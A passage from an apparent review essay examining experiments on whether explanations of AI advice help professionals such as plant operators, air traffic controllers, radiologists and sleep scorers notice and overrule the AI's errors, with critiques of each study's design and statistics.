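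The scenario with the failed nitrogen supply included something close to an AI error. The AI first diagnosed a fault in the control valve, and identified the supply as the cause only when it checked again ten seconds later. Checking the logs to see whether people acted on the first diagnosis would be a small but interesting test.

Lower awareness would probably make errors harder to catch, because someone who hasn't been watching the pressure has little to compare a bad suggestion with. But the experiment can't show whether explanations reduce awareness or protect it, because it only compares AI support with none. Everyone with the AI saw the suspected fault and its likely consequences in the suggestion box, along with the recommended steps.

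Abbas and colleagues found that participants who rated the AI as easier to understand tended to have better situation awareness. The explanations may have helped them follow events, or people who followed events closely may have found the explanations easier to understand. Hiding the suspected fault and its consequences from a randomly chosen half of the AI group would help settle this.

### Feature weights and rules in maintenance decisions

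Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe G. (2021) varied the explanation but kept the AI's output the same in *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*. Automation transparency is the human-factors term for displays that show what an automated system is doing and why. The 24 participants were chemical engineering students at the University of Toronto, ten of whom had worked in process operations.

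Participants judged whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, had a minor malfunction or had failed. They saw the AI's estimate in all four blocks of 12 cases. One block had no explanation, one had a chart with the weights of five sensor features, one had the rules behind the estimate, and one had both the chart and the rules. A rule might be that the pump has a minor malfunction if the oil pressure is below a certain threshold.

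The AI's estimate was wrong in 8 of the 48 cases. In four, it relied on features that the fictional company's guidelines didn't allow, and in the other four it gave too much weight to a noisy measurement. Feature weights should be especially good at revealing such errors, because someone inspecting the chart can see that a feature shouldn't have been used or has too much weight.

None of the explanations significantly changed how often people correctly rejected the AI's estimate (p = 0.83) or correctly followed it (p = 0.12). Trust, workload and response time didn't change significantly either. The published test statistic for confidence corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, not the 0.66 in the paper, so that result was closer to significance than it appears.

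These results don't rule out that the explanations helped people catch errors. Each person saw only two wrong estimates per type of display, so the result for each display is based on 48 decisions. The published figures for feature weights are compatible with a large benefit or a moderate harm. If people had rejected half of the wrong estimates without an explanation, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share rejected with feature weights would run from 37 to 77 percent.

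The task also limited how much explanations could help. Participants had learned to find the right answer by reading five values, comparing them with thresholds and averaging the resulting probabilities. They could do this with every display, so anyone who did it carefully would notice a wrong estimate without looking at the explanation. The study took four and a half hours on average, including training and questionnaires, which leaves at most five and a half minutes per case.

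Explanations are supposed to spare people from recalculating estimates, but response times didn't fall. A better test would give technicians time to recalculate only a few estimates. If explanations help them choose which ones to recalculate, they should catch more errors in the same time than technicians without explanations.

Rajabiyazdi and colleagues note as another limitation that they reduced the original model's 68 features to five per component so that people could do the task by hand. They also calculated the weights themselves instead of taking them from the model. A technician with a real system might need an explanation more, but might also find it much harder to read.

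Vehicle maintenance offers a more natural way to create known faults. Researchers have used a driving simulator in which the vehicle starts to break down and the driver has to identify the fault from the AI's output, either alone or with a graph, a text or both. Because drivers have to diagnose the fault while driving, they have less opportunity to work everything out for themselves. To measure how well people catch the AI's errors, such a test also needs to include faults that the AI diagnoses wrongly and report the results for those faults separately.

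### Spacecraft anomalies and the accuracy of the AI

Explanations had clearer benefits in a diagnosis task from spaceflight. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* that communication with mission control takes longer as a crew travels farther from Earth, so an AI on board may have to help when something goes wrong. Like plant operators, the crew would see abnormal readings and have to decide what caused them.

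In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 people to an AI with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person had one session with explanations and one without, so the comparison isolates the effect of the explanations. People performed better with explanations, as measured by how many anomalies they diagnosed correctly and how long they took. Their trust, situation awareness and confidence were also higher.

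The spaceflight result for situation awareness is encouraging after the chemical plant experiment, because it suggests that AI advice needn't make people less aware of what is happening, at least if it comes with reasons. But the two experiments used different tasks. The spaceflight experiment also compared two kinds of AI support with each other, so awareness might have been better with no AI at all.

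The AI's accuracy significantly affected people's performance, workload and confidence, but not their trust. With only ten people per accuracy level, the study could easily have missed a difference in trust. Still, people overseeing an unreliable AI should trust it less, and the study found no sign that they did. If explanations raised trust in the least accurate AI as much as in the most accurate one, they could have encouraged people to follow bad advice.

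As in the used-car experiment, better average performance doesn't rule this out. The most useful comparison for oversight would be how often the low-accuracy group, which saw the most errors, correctly overrode the AI with and without explanations.

A later experiment, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), compared two levels of explanation. The basic version described the likelihood of a diagnosis in words, and the advanced version gave a number and a detailed justification. People did worse on every measure when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the advanced version was particularly effective at improving their performance in those cases.

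This is promising because checking is most worthwhile in uncertain cases. But an uncertain diagnosis can still be right, so the finding doesn't show that people caught more errors. The benefit could also have come from the numbers alone. If the AI rates two faults as "likely", people may accept the first one on the list, but if it gives the faults 52 and 48 percent, they know to look further. Comparing the results with those of a group that saw only the numbers would show whether the reasons helped.

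The researchers also tested the assistant, Daphne, with trained professionals, whose results differed from those of other participants. Daniel Selva, one of the researchers, told Texas A&M Engineering that their training and experience probably explained part of the difference, and that they had also spent more time with the assistant. The students in the maintenance and chemical plant experiments may likewise have responded differently from experienced staff.

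### Finding causes in semiconductor production

Engineers can also use explanations to find out why a process produces defects. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) used them for this purpose at a Hitachi ABB factory in Lenzburg, Switzerland. The factory makes transistor chips in 200 production steps, and its engineers wanted to know which steps caused low yields, meaning a low share of chips passing the final test.

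The researchers trained a model to predict the yield of 1,197 batches from 3,614 measurements. They then used SHAP, which divides each prediction among its inputs, to calculate the importance of each production step:

importance of a step = sum, over its measurements, of the average size of their SHAP values

Using absolute sizes kept positive and negative contributions from canceling out. An implantation step, which alters the electrical properties of the silicon, ranked first at 4.18, and an etching step second at 2.30. Only one of the 3,614 measurements had a strong simple correlation with yield, so the usual correlation analysis would have missed much of this.

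The engineers then contributed knowledge that wasn't in the model. They couldn't change the important measurements directly, but they suspected that the measurements depended on which machine had processed the wafers, the thin slices of silicon from which chips are cut. The researchers therefore compared the SHAP values by machine and chose the machine with the best average for each step.

Hitachi ABB then tested the choices on a new batch of 24 wafers, divided into four groups of six. The yield score in the table runs from 0 for the worst earlier batch to 100 for the best.

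| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Yield score |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly rated | Poorly rated | 38.2 |
| Recommended | Poorly rated | 50.6 |
| Poorly rated | Recommended | 85.7 |
| Recommended | Recommended | 86.0 |

With both recommended machines, the factory lost 21.7 percent fewer chips than its past average. This is a fairer figure than the difference between 38.2 and 86.0, because the comparison group used machines with some of the worst ratings. Most of the gain came from the etching machine. Once that was in use, the recommended implantation machine added only 0.3 points, although SHAP had ranked implantation as the more important step. Senoner and colleagues explain that the poor implantation machines had been in use more often, so they accounted for more of the past variation. They also note that the two effects don't simply add up, since one machine can't save a chip that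 the other has ruined.

The company later applied the method to another chip and changed two etching steps, after which yield losses fell by 51.3 percent. This figure compares earlier and later months, so other changes in the factory may have contributed. But Hitachi ABB's usual methods, which combined correlation analysis with expert knowledge, hadn't identified either step.

In the EXPLAIN evaluations, operators made mistakes by treating features that were important to the model as causes. The semiconductor engineers could have made the same mistake, since SHAP shows only what the model associates with yield, but they could test the supposed causes on real wafers. They later found likely physical explanations. The poorly performing implantation machines tended to contaminate wafers with particles, and one type of etching machine scratched wafers during loading.

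Such a test protects well against false alarms. If SHAP had identified a harmless machine as the cause, the yield would have stayed the same, and the company would have lost a little time and perhaps some wafers. The test doesn't catch misses, because nobody tests a step that the model ranks as unimportant. A control-room operator dealing with falling tank pressure usually can't run an experiment and has to decide within minutes whether the advice makes sense.

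The factory results are good evidence that explanations can lead engineers to causes they had overlooked, but don't show how well engineers recognise bad explanations. The researchers could test this by mixing in meaningless rankings from a model trained on shuffled yield data and counting how many the engineers reject before using any wafers.

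## Simulator studies with nuclear operators and air traffic controllers

Simulators let researchers test whether an explanation helps professionals in situations too dangerous to create in real life, such as a reactor overheating or two airliners drifting towards each other. This makes simulators an obvious place to test whether operators catch an automated system's errors, but most simulator studies so far have measured other things, such as how well a crew runs the plant or how readily a controller accepts advice.

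### Realistic events and few crews

A full-scope simulator reproduces a plant's control room and calculates how the whole plant responds to the crew's actions. Licensed crews can work in it much as they do at their own plant, while researchers trigger a fault and measure how long they take to notice it. In the formaldehyde experiment, by contrast, most volunteers were students.

The drawback is a small sample. In *Nuclear reactor crew evaluation of a computerized operator support system HMI*, two licensed crews of three people evaluated a support system for one part of a reactor. Crew members talk to each other and act together, so the study has two independent observations rather than six. If each crew worked once with an explanation and once without it, both would do better with it a quarter of the time even if it made no difference. A two-sided sign test would need at least six crews to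 give a p-value below 0.05, and with only six, all of them would have to do better with the explanation (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03).

It is also hard to stage many automation errors in a simulator. An inspector can judge hundreds of boards in an hour, but one serious error in a control room may take up a whole scenario, and a crew that has just caught one will be watching for the next.

### Automation transparency and explanations of AI

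Nuclear researchers usually discuss explanations under the term "automation transparency", as in the hydraulic maintenance experiment. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out that engineers in some other fields use "transparency" to mean nearly the opposite, a system that works so smoothly that its user doesn't notice it.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a cautionary example. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. In two fatal accidents the sensor was faulty, so MCAS did the wrong thing even though it followed its rules. The pilots couldn't tell that it had activated, let alone why. A display that named MCAS and showed the sensor reading behind its action would have been an explanation in much the same sense as a heatmap, and the pilots could have checked that reading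 against their other instruments.

The analogy with AI explanations is weaker where the AI is a trained model. A display can state the actual rule when automation follows fixed rules, but a heatmap or a list of SHAP values simplifies a model too complex to show in full, and can mislead. Skraaning and colleagues call rule-based automation a glass box and a trained model a translucent box, which offers useful but limited insight.

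The two kinds of system also make different errors. Rule-based automation tends to fail when a sensor breaks or when something happens that its designers didn't foresee, whereas a trained model can misjudge an ordinary situation with every sensor working. Good results with rule-based automation may therefore overstate the benefits to expect with AI, but bad results are more likely to carry over, because if an accurate display can distract a crew, an approximate one is unlikely to do better.

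### Three experiments with licensed nuclear crews

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators. The first two concerned automation of single components, such as controllers and interlocks (which block an action under unsafe conditions). The third concerned automation that carried out whole procedures and so took over running the plant.

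*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of transparency research by Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), describes the displays and outcomes more fully. For component automation, the more transparent versions showed automatic activity beside the relevant component, added dedicated displays for controllers and programs, and gave spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing. For procedure automation, two extra displays showed which part of a sequence was running, any alerts, the remaining actions, and current and past activity. Without these displays, operators had to work out what was happening from the plant's readings.

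| Outcome with more transparency | Component automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Procedure automation (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting process deviations | Better | Worse |
| Verifying system information | More | Less |
| Responding to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Achieving the goals of the task | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better in experiment 2 only | No difference |

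In the second experiment, operators reported better situation awareness when spoken messages told them which equipment had failed and why, but not when the messages told them only what had happened. This is a small piece of evidence for giving reasons as well as status. However, the operators rated their own awareness, and van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire measures confidence in one's awareness more than awareness itself.

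The third experiment matters more for AI oversight, because an AI agent working through a long task is more like procedure automation than an interlock. Crews supervised the automated start-up of a cold plant and had to step in when it was interrupted. With the extra displays, they noticed fewer process deviations and checked less of the process information. Their ratings of their own performance didn't change, so the problem wouldn't have shown up in a questionnaire.

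Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that crews struggled to watch the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention. Skraaning and colleagues warn that showing operators how automation works can overload them and distract them from their main task. They cite a 2009 simulator experiment, apparently the one described here. Similarly, people in the chocolate study who looked at a misplaced box searched less of the mould.

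Separate displays are unlikely to be the whole reason, because the component experiments also used some. The crews' role may matter more. An operator running the plant can use information about an interlock immediately, while an operator supervising a procedure has to watch the information as well as the procedure. The third experiment differed from the first two in both the type of automation and the way the information appeared, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. A useful next test would be to show the procedure automation's activity on the ordinary plant displays.

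Detecting deviations is closer to catching the automation's errors than rating trust is, but a deviation can also come from a leaking valve while the automation works correctly. Crews in these experiments had to deal with upsets and interruptions, but none of the outcomes in the review measures how many wrong automatic actions they overruled. The component experiments therefore support transparency as a way to help crews run a plant, but they are weaker evidence that it helps crews catch the automation's mistakes.

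### Personalised advice for air traffic controllers

Air traffic research is closer to the rest of this subject, because the AI proposes an action and a person decides what to do with it. MAHALO, a European research project, tested such a system with experienced controllers in Italy and Sweden. The AI detected when two aircraft were on course to come too close and advised turning one of them. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues varied whose style the advice followed and how much information came with it.

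Controllers first solved 36 conflicts without AI. Four to six weeks later, they received advice of three kinds:

- personal advice, based on how that controller had solved the same conflicts
- group advice, from a model trained on many controllers' solutions
- optimised advice, from a model that ignored controllers' habits and tried to keep aircraft apart with little detour

Each kind came with three levels of transparency. The lowest showed only a line for the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the available speeds and headings, with red zones for those that would cause a conflict. The highest also added text explaining the solution and stating how close the two aircraft would come to each other. Every controller saw all nine combinations in each of two traffic situations.

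The project's guidelines mention 36 controllers, which matches the 1,296 recorded solutions if each person solved 36 conflicts. But Westin and colleagues report 34 participants and analysed 32, of whom 18 were in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The simulator was simpler than those in the nuclear experiments. It ran on a laptop with a large screen, at twice normal speed, and controllers didn't have to talk to pilots by radio.

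Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure. The kind of advice did matter, but not in a consistent way, as the controllers' ratings of agreement show:

| Trial and conflict | Advice with the highest agreement |
|---|---|
| Italy, first conflict | Optimised, above personal and group |
| Italy, second conflict | Depended on the level of transparency |
| Sweden, first conflict | Personal and optimised, above group |
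| Sweden, second conflict | Personal and group, above optimised |

The personal models were rather weak, so we can't conclude from this that controllers simply preferred personalised advice. There were only six solutions per controller for each conflict, and most controllers didn't solve the same conflict the same way every time. This was too little data to train stable personal models, so the researchers derived each one from patterns in the controller's solutions.

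The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came early and left about 7 nautical miles between the aircraft, while in Sweden it came later and left about 10.5. Both distances are above the 5 nautical miles that controllers commonly have to maintain at cruising altitude, so the disagreement was mostly about style and efficiency.

### When more information lowered agreement

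In the second Italian conflict, the effect of transparency on agreement depended on the kind of advice (p = .011). As transparency increased, agreement with group advice rose, while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell.

Westin and colleagues looked for a reason in each controller's preferred distance between aircraft. They split the controllers in half by how close their usual distance was to that of the optimised advice. In the second Italian conflict, at the highest transparency, the half with similar habits typically left the advised distance unchanged, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. In the second Swedish conflict, the corresponding changes were 1.05 nautical miles for the half with similar habits and 3.24 for the other half.

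The diagram and text probably made the intended distance easier to see, so controllers could compare it with their own preference and accept it if they liked it or change it if they didn't. These results are weaker evidence than the trial's main comparisons, because splitting the controllers this way allows 84 tests (seven measures, four conflicts and three levels of transparency). About four would be significant by chance, and the paper reports 11. Some of the effects are probably real, but no single result deserves much weight.

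Even so, controllers did the kind of checking that explanations are supposed to encourage. They read the reason, compared it with what they knew and acted on the difference. But they were checking whether the advice matched their habits. Westin and colleagues describe no deliberately unsafe advice, and they did not score controllers on rejecting bad advice. Controllers in Italy couldn't reject advice outright, though they could adjust the heading or change the aircraft's altitude instead. Only the Swedish version had a reject button that let controllers work with the other aircraft.

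### Why acceptance is a misleading outcome

Acceptance is a popular outcome because researchers can record it without deciding which advice was right. That is also its weakness. The share of advice that people accept depends on both override rates:

acceptance = AI accuracy × (1 − wrong override rate) + (1 − AI accuracy) × (1 − correct override rate)

A perfect overseer would accept all the right advice and none of the wrong advice, so their acceptance rate would equal the AI's accuracy. If an AI is right 90 percent of the time and controllers accept 95 percent of its advice, they are accepting at least half of its errors. At 98 percent acceptance, the minimum rises to four fifths.

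An unchanged acceptance rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose half of the advice is good and, without an explanation, controllers accept 80 percent of the good advice and 40 percent of the bad, or 60 percent overall. If they accept 90 percent of the good advice and 30 percent of the bad when given an explanation, the overall rate is still 60 percent. The explanation has made them better at telling good advice from bad, but a study that measured only overall acceptance would show no effect.

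The lack of a main effect in MAHALO could therefore mean that the diagrams and texts did nothing, or that they moved responses in opposite directions. Westin and colleagues similarly argue that transparency should raise acceptance of good advice and lower acceptance of poor advice, and that designers should aim for informed decisions instead of agreement.

The project's guidelines are less careful. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, conclude that highly personalised advice with little transparency worked best, and that controllers don't need transparency while the system is working correctly. This may be true, but controllers oversee the system in case it makes a mistake, and they need some way to tell when it does.

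A personalised AI that imitates a controller will tend to repeat that controller's mistakes, so its agreement with the controller is poor evidence that a plan is safe. That agreement may still discourage the controller from looking for a mistake, much as agreement between the separate verdicts seems to have done in the used-car experiment.

### Heatmaps and storyboards for 21 controllers

A second European project, ARTIMATION, compared different explanations of the same kind of advice. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The abstract lists 10 experts and 11 students, but the description of the participants and the later interviews list 11 experts and 10 students. The experts were mostly instructors, along with former controllers now working in research or training. The students were about to start work at a control centre.

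The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate sets of flight paths, keeps mostly the best ones and recombines and alters them over many rounds. It scores each set on how long any conflict lasts, how far the aircraft fly and how many turns they make. Participants saw its solution in one of three forms:

- AI without explanation, which showed the new flight paths and the instructions to give
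- a heatmap, which coloured the safe paths the algorithm had explored in green and the conflicting ones in red
- a storyboard, which showed the solution step by step, a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller waited

In each case, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the advice for 30 to 60 seconds, drew their own solution and filled in a questionnaire. The researchers also recorded brain activity.

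Participants found the AI without an explanation easier to understand than the version with the storyboard (p = .030), and more acceptable than the versions with the heatmap (p = .033) or the storyboard (p < .001). Trust didn't differ significantly between the three versions. In the interviews, all 11 experts preferred the version without an explanation, mainly because they could decide faster with it. Six of the ten students also preferred it, while three chose the heatmap and one the storyboard.

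An index based on the brain recordings, meant to capture a person's immediate attraction to what they see, was highest for the heatmap among students and for the storyboard among experts. This doesn't match what the experts said, but none of the differences were statistically significant, so they are a poor reason to doubt the experts' statements.

Students almost always gave higher ratings than experts, reporting more trust, better understanding and a greater benefit to their work. When shown the heatmap, they also agreed with the advice clearly more often than experts did. Hurter and colleagues think experts judged the AI's solution against their own, which they assumed was better, while students treated the two as equally good. Some students said they doubted their own plan when the AI proposed a different one.

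The students' response could be more dangerous for oversight than the experts', because a person who gives up a sound plan when the AI recommends a different one will also follow the AI when it is wrong. In a study that aimed for acceptance, the same response would count as a success. The experts' habit of starting from their own solution is a natural safeguard, although it will also lead them to discard some good advice.

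The study tested neither possibility. Hurter and colleagues describe no deliberately bad solutions, and participants only stated whether they agreed with each solution. The researchers measured "task performance" through four ratings, such as whether the tool would help people solve conflicts faster. They report a significant correlation between these ratings and acceptance, which means only that people who liked the tool also tended to expect it to help them. The solutions that participants drew would be better evidence, because researchers could check whether each drawing kept the aircraft apart and whether people drew worse solutions after seeing bad advice.

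Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) call this a low-fidelity simulation in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*. Participants dealt with one conflict at a time and had up to a minute to read the explanation, which is more time than a busy shift would allow. Controllers still worried that the heatmap covered important radar information and that the storyboard would absorb their attention, as the extra displays seem to have done in the third nuclear experiment. They thought detailed explanations would be more useful in training, and the guidelines also recommend them for planning, where there is more time.

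### Experiments that score rejected advice

Some transparency researchers include wrong advice in their experiments and count how often people reject it. Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. In six of them, people had to respond to proposals. In three of those six, people with more transparent systems accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones. None of the six reported a drop in accuracy.

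This is encouraging, but most of the tasks were military ones, such as choosing which drones to send to defend a base, and 12 of the 17 experiments used people who weren't experts in the task. In one of the few experiments with professionals, airline pilots reviewed a system's proposals for diverting aircraft to other airports. They verified the proposals less when the system was more transparent, which saves time but removes a safeguard against bad proposals.

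Later results are more mixed. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* summarises research in which transparency usually helped people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, sometimes made no difference, and in one case made them less accurate because they agreed too readily. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), greater transparency led people to check the automation less and did not make their decisions more accurate. They rejected more wrong advice when a mission was high-risk, but not when transparency was greater.

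Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, note that transparency can make people both more accurate and more inclined to agree. The boxes in the chocolate study had both effects. These drone experiments show that scoring rejections is quite practical. A controller study could do the same by including some advice that would bring aircraft too close together.

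### Newer work with operators

In recent studies, researchers have mostly asked operators what they want or proposed new designs. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries about an imaginary AI that proposes solutions to conflicts between aircraft. All eight wanted explanations for use in writing reports, and seven wanted them for justifying a decision to a supervisor. They needed explanations less when the AI's advice matched their own view.

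That preference makes sense for someone with little time, and it fits the MAHALO guidelines, which recommend explanations mainly for disagreements. But if the controller and the AI both miss the same aircraft, the controller will see no disagreement and won't ask for the explanation that might have revealed the mistake.

*AutoGraph* (2025) reports a test in which six graduate students used software that carries out control-room procedures, in a simulator of a plant with two gas-cooled reactors. The researchers offered a prize to whoever finished fastest, hoping that time pressure would make the students commit errors. They also gave the students a verification card of the kind that nuclear plants use, and nobody skipped a step. Because the experiment was meant to provoke the students' own mistakes, it provides little evidence about whether operators notice the automation's mistakes.

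*Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a display that marks the likely cause of a fault on a map of the nuclear plant. A neural network diagnoses the fault using 391 measurements from 30 systems and components. A second method traces each diagnosis back through the network to the measurements that contributed most. The design then keeps only the evidence in favour of the diagnosis and drops any cause that doesn't fit a model of how energy and material flow through the plant.

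Shin and colleagues want to spare operators confusing information, and a map with two marked components is easier to read than a list of 391 numbers. But both filters could hide an AI error. If the network has diagnosed a pump fault from a measurement that has no physical connection to the pump, the operator needs to know that, but the filter would remove it and leave a plausible explanation of a wrong diagnosis. Before a plant adopts such a display, crews should try it in a simulator with and without the filters, using both correct and wrong diagnoses.

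## How results differ between professions

Nuclear crews and air traffic controllers seldom had to reject advice that was clearly wrong, so their results are hard to compare with those of factory inspectors. The radiologists' results are much easier to compare, because Senoner and colleagues gave them almost the same experiment as the Siemens workers. Heatmaps made the radiologists more accurate too, but radiologists with heatmaps caught a smaller share of the AI's errors than those without.

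### Radiologists and factory workers

In early 2024, 113 radiologists in the United States each judged 50 chest X-rays online. Seven of the X-rays showed at least one lung lesion, a lump that may be cancer. Everyone saw the AI's score from 0 to 100, and 52 of them also saw a heatmap.

The design was mostly the same as in the factory experiment. In both experiments, 14 percent of the images were faulty, a score below 90 meant that the AI suspected a problem, and the researchers didn't say how accurate the AI was. The AI also raised three false alarms and missed two faulty images in each.

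| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Lesion detection rate | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Correct override rate | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Typical time per image | 10.7 s | 10.3 s | – |

Heatmaps did not change how often radiologists detected lesions, so the whole gain in balanced accuracy came from fewer false alarms on healthy X-rays. Radiologists without heatmaps reported a lesion in about 14 of the 43 healthy X-rays, compared with about 10 for those with heatmaps.

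The radiologists with heatmaps scored slightly higher than the AI on balanced accuracy because this measure gives the 7 X-rays with lesions as much weight in total as the 43 without. If every X-ray counts equally, heatmaps raised the radiologists' accuracy from 71 to 79 percent, while the AI alone scored 90 percent.

Each radiologist saw 45 correct outputs and 5 wrong ones. On average, radiologists with heatmaps overruled about 8 of the correct outputs, compared with 12 for those without. But the radiologists with heatmaps also accepted slightly more of the wrong outputs, 2.5 compared with 2.1.

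The heatmaps mainly made radiologists less willing to overrule the AI. In signal detection terms, their reluctance to overrule it (c) rose from 0.20 to 0.45, while their ability to tell its wrong outputs from its right ones (d') rose only from about 0.8 to 0.9. If we treat every decision as independent, the change in c is more than four times its standard error, and the change in d' is only 1.3 times its standard error. This result looks much more like that of the used-car experiment than that of the factory one.

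The drop in error catching could be due to chance. The published rates correspond to 176 errors caught out of 305 without heatmaps and 132 out of 260 with them. Under the same assumption of independence, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 1. These data don't prove that heatmaps did harm, but they make a gain as large as the factory's 10.5 points very unlikely, at least on these five X-rays.

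The detection rate also gives some indication of which AI errors the radiologists accepted. They overlooked about 0.7 lesions each on average, so even if the AI had missed all of those too, they caught about two thirds of its misses. Most of the errors they accepted must therefore have been false alarms. By this reasoning, they accepted at least 48 percent of the false alarms without heatmaps and at least 60 percent with them. This is surprising because heatmaps should help more with false alarms than with misses.

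The results for accuracy are consistent across the two settings, but only the factory workers became better at overruling wrong outputs. Senoner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their results are consistent overall, and name better overruling as one of the main reasons why explanations help.

The comparison between the two professions is tentative because each result depends on only five AI errors. The radiologists with heatmaps also had more experience than those without (15.4 years versus 11.9), though the gain in accuracy remained after adjusting for experience.

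### Sleep scorers and the timing of AI help

Sleep scorers read overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing, pulse and movement, and mark arousals (brief disruptions of sleep). Kraft and colleagues had eight professional scorers do this with an AI that suggested where arousals began. The scorers either saw the suggestions from the start or, in a quality control setup, marked a recording on their own and then used the suggestions to revise their work. They worked each way once with explanations and once without.

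The explanations showed which signals had contributed most to a suggestion. Scorers with explanations could also see the AI's confidence over time and the threshold above which it made a suggestion, so the study can't separate the effect of showing these signals from the effect of showing a confidence score.

To measure performance on individual arousals, the researchers used the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

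F1 combines precision, the share of marked arousals that are real, and recall, the share of real arousals that the scorer marked. For their main comparison, the researchers divided each scorer's F1 by the AI's F1 on the same recording.

| When the AI helped | Explanation | Scorers' F1 | AI's F1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | No | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| From the start | Yes | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
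| Quality control | No | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Quality control | Yes | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

In quality control, the ratio was about 30 percent higher with explanations (p = .047). When the AI helped from the start, the difference was 8 percent and could easily be due to chance.

The scorers' own F1 was only about 13 percent higher, and the rest of the 30 percent gain comes from dividing by a lower AI score. When the AI helped from the start, F1 was lower with explanations. All eight scorers worked from the same recording within each row of the table, but each row used a different patient's recording, so an easier recording could produce the same pattern.

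The ratio is also a poor measure of oversight, because a scorer who accepted every suggestion and added nothing would get a perfect 1. Kraft and colleagues acknowledge that a high ratio may reflect compliance rather than improvement.

Doctors mostly use the number of arousals per hour of sleep, so the researchers also compared total counts. In quality control, the median accuracy of the count was about 86 percent with explanations and 80 percent without. Counts were significantly more accurate when help came as quality control than when it was available from the start, but explanations had no significant effect. A correct count is weak evidence of good oversight, because a false arousal can cancel out a missed one.

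The researchers also built a second set of correct answers from the scorers' unaided work and the original clinical labels, which gives more direct evidence of whether scorers caught the AI's errors. By this consensus, the AI made 73 correct suggestions and 137 false ones on the two quality-control recordings. After reviewing them, scorers had on average 13 more genuine arousals than before, but also 34 more false ones. They rarely deleted anything, and their F1 score hardly changed. Kraft and colleagues conclude that scorers generally couldn't tell the AI's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones.

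That analysis combines the recordings with and without explanations, so it can't show whether explanations made scorers more or less careful. Scorers added more arousals when they had explanations. This fits the idea that explanations persuade people, but the difference between recordings could also explain it.

The scorers rated the AI with explanations at 9.0 out of 10 for usefulness and 8.8 for trust, compared with 7.4 and 7.3 without them. One scorer, who had the lowest precision in the group, said that the AI had marked 95 percent of arousals correctly. Explanations increased the working time from 38 to 66 minutes in quality control and from 18 to 36 minutes when the AI helped from the start, partly because the researchers had told the scorers to engage with the explanations.

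### Biased AI, fraud and surgery

Researchers can also create errors by giving people a deliberately biased AI. This is useful because real systems often fail in systematic ways. A good test would count how many people notice the bias.

The medical study mentioned earlier is a randomised survey on diagnosing hospital patients, which Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to Senoner and colleagues, explanations of the unbiased AI raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. The survey also included a biased AI, and that average doesn't measure whether explanations helped anyone recognise the bias, which matters more for oversight.

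Fraud detection is an awkward test of error catching for a different reason. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021), analysts at an online retailer reviewed payments that the AI was unsure about. They could see the payment details, the AI's risk score and an explanation. A middling score isn't a clear verdict, so analysts often have nothing to overrule, and the explanation has to help them decide rather than catch a mistake.

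When Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the task under more realistic conditions, they found no evidence of a benefit from explanations. They also interviewed the analysts, who wanted explanations they could easily check against other data or their team's usual practice. One analyst pointed out that the experiment was less stressful than real work because it left more time for each transaction.

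One task in surgery is closer to industrial inspection. Before a surgeon drills into bone, software may align a live X-ray with an earlier three-dimensional scan, and someone has to check the alignment. *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality* (Cho, Do and colleagues, 2025) studied this check with five engineers, the kind of people who might do it in future. An AI that was right 76 percent of the time recommended accepting or rejecting each alignment. Its explanation was a heatmap and an indication of whether it was certain.

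Adjusted for how often the AI makes each kind of error, the engineers' accuracy was 55 percent unaided, 71 percent with the AI and 68 percent with the AI and its explanation. Explanations modestly helped the engineers catch some of the AI's errors, although the engineers still missed many. If real, this pattern of slightly better error catching and lower accuracy would be the reverse of the radiologists' result. But each engineer judged only 12 cases per condition, half of them AI errors, so each condition had only 30 decisions on AI errors. The engineers also rated the AI with explanations as more trustworthy and helpful, although their accuracy was no better.

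### Reviews across different fields

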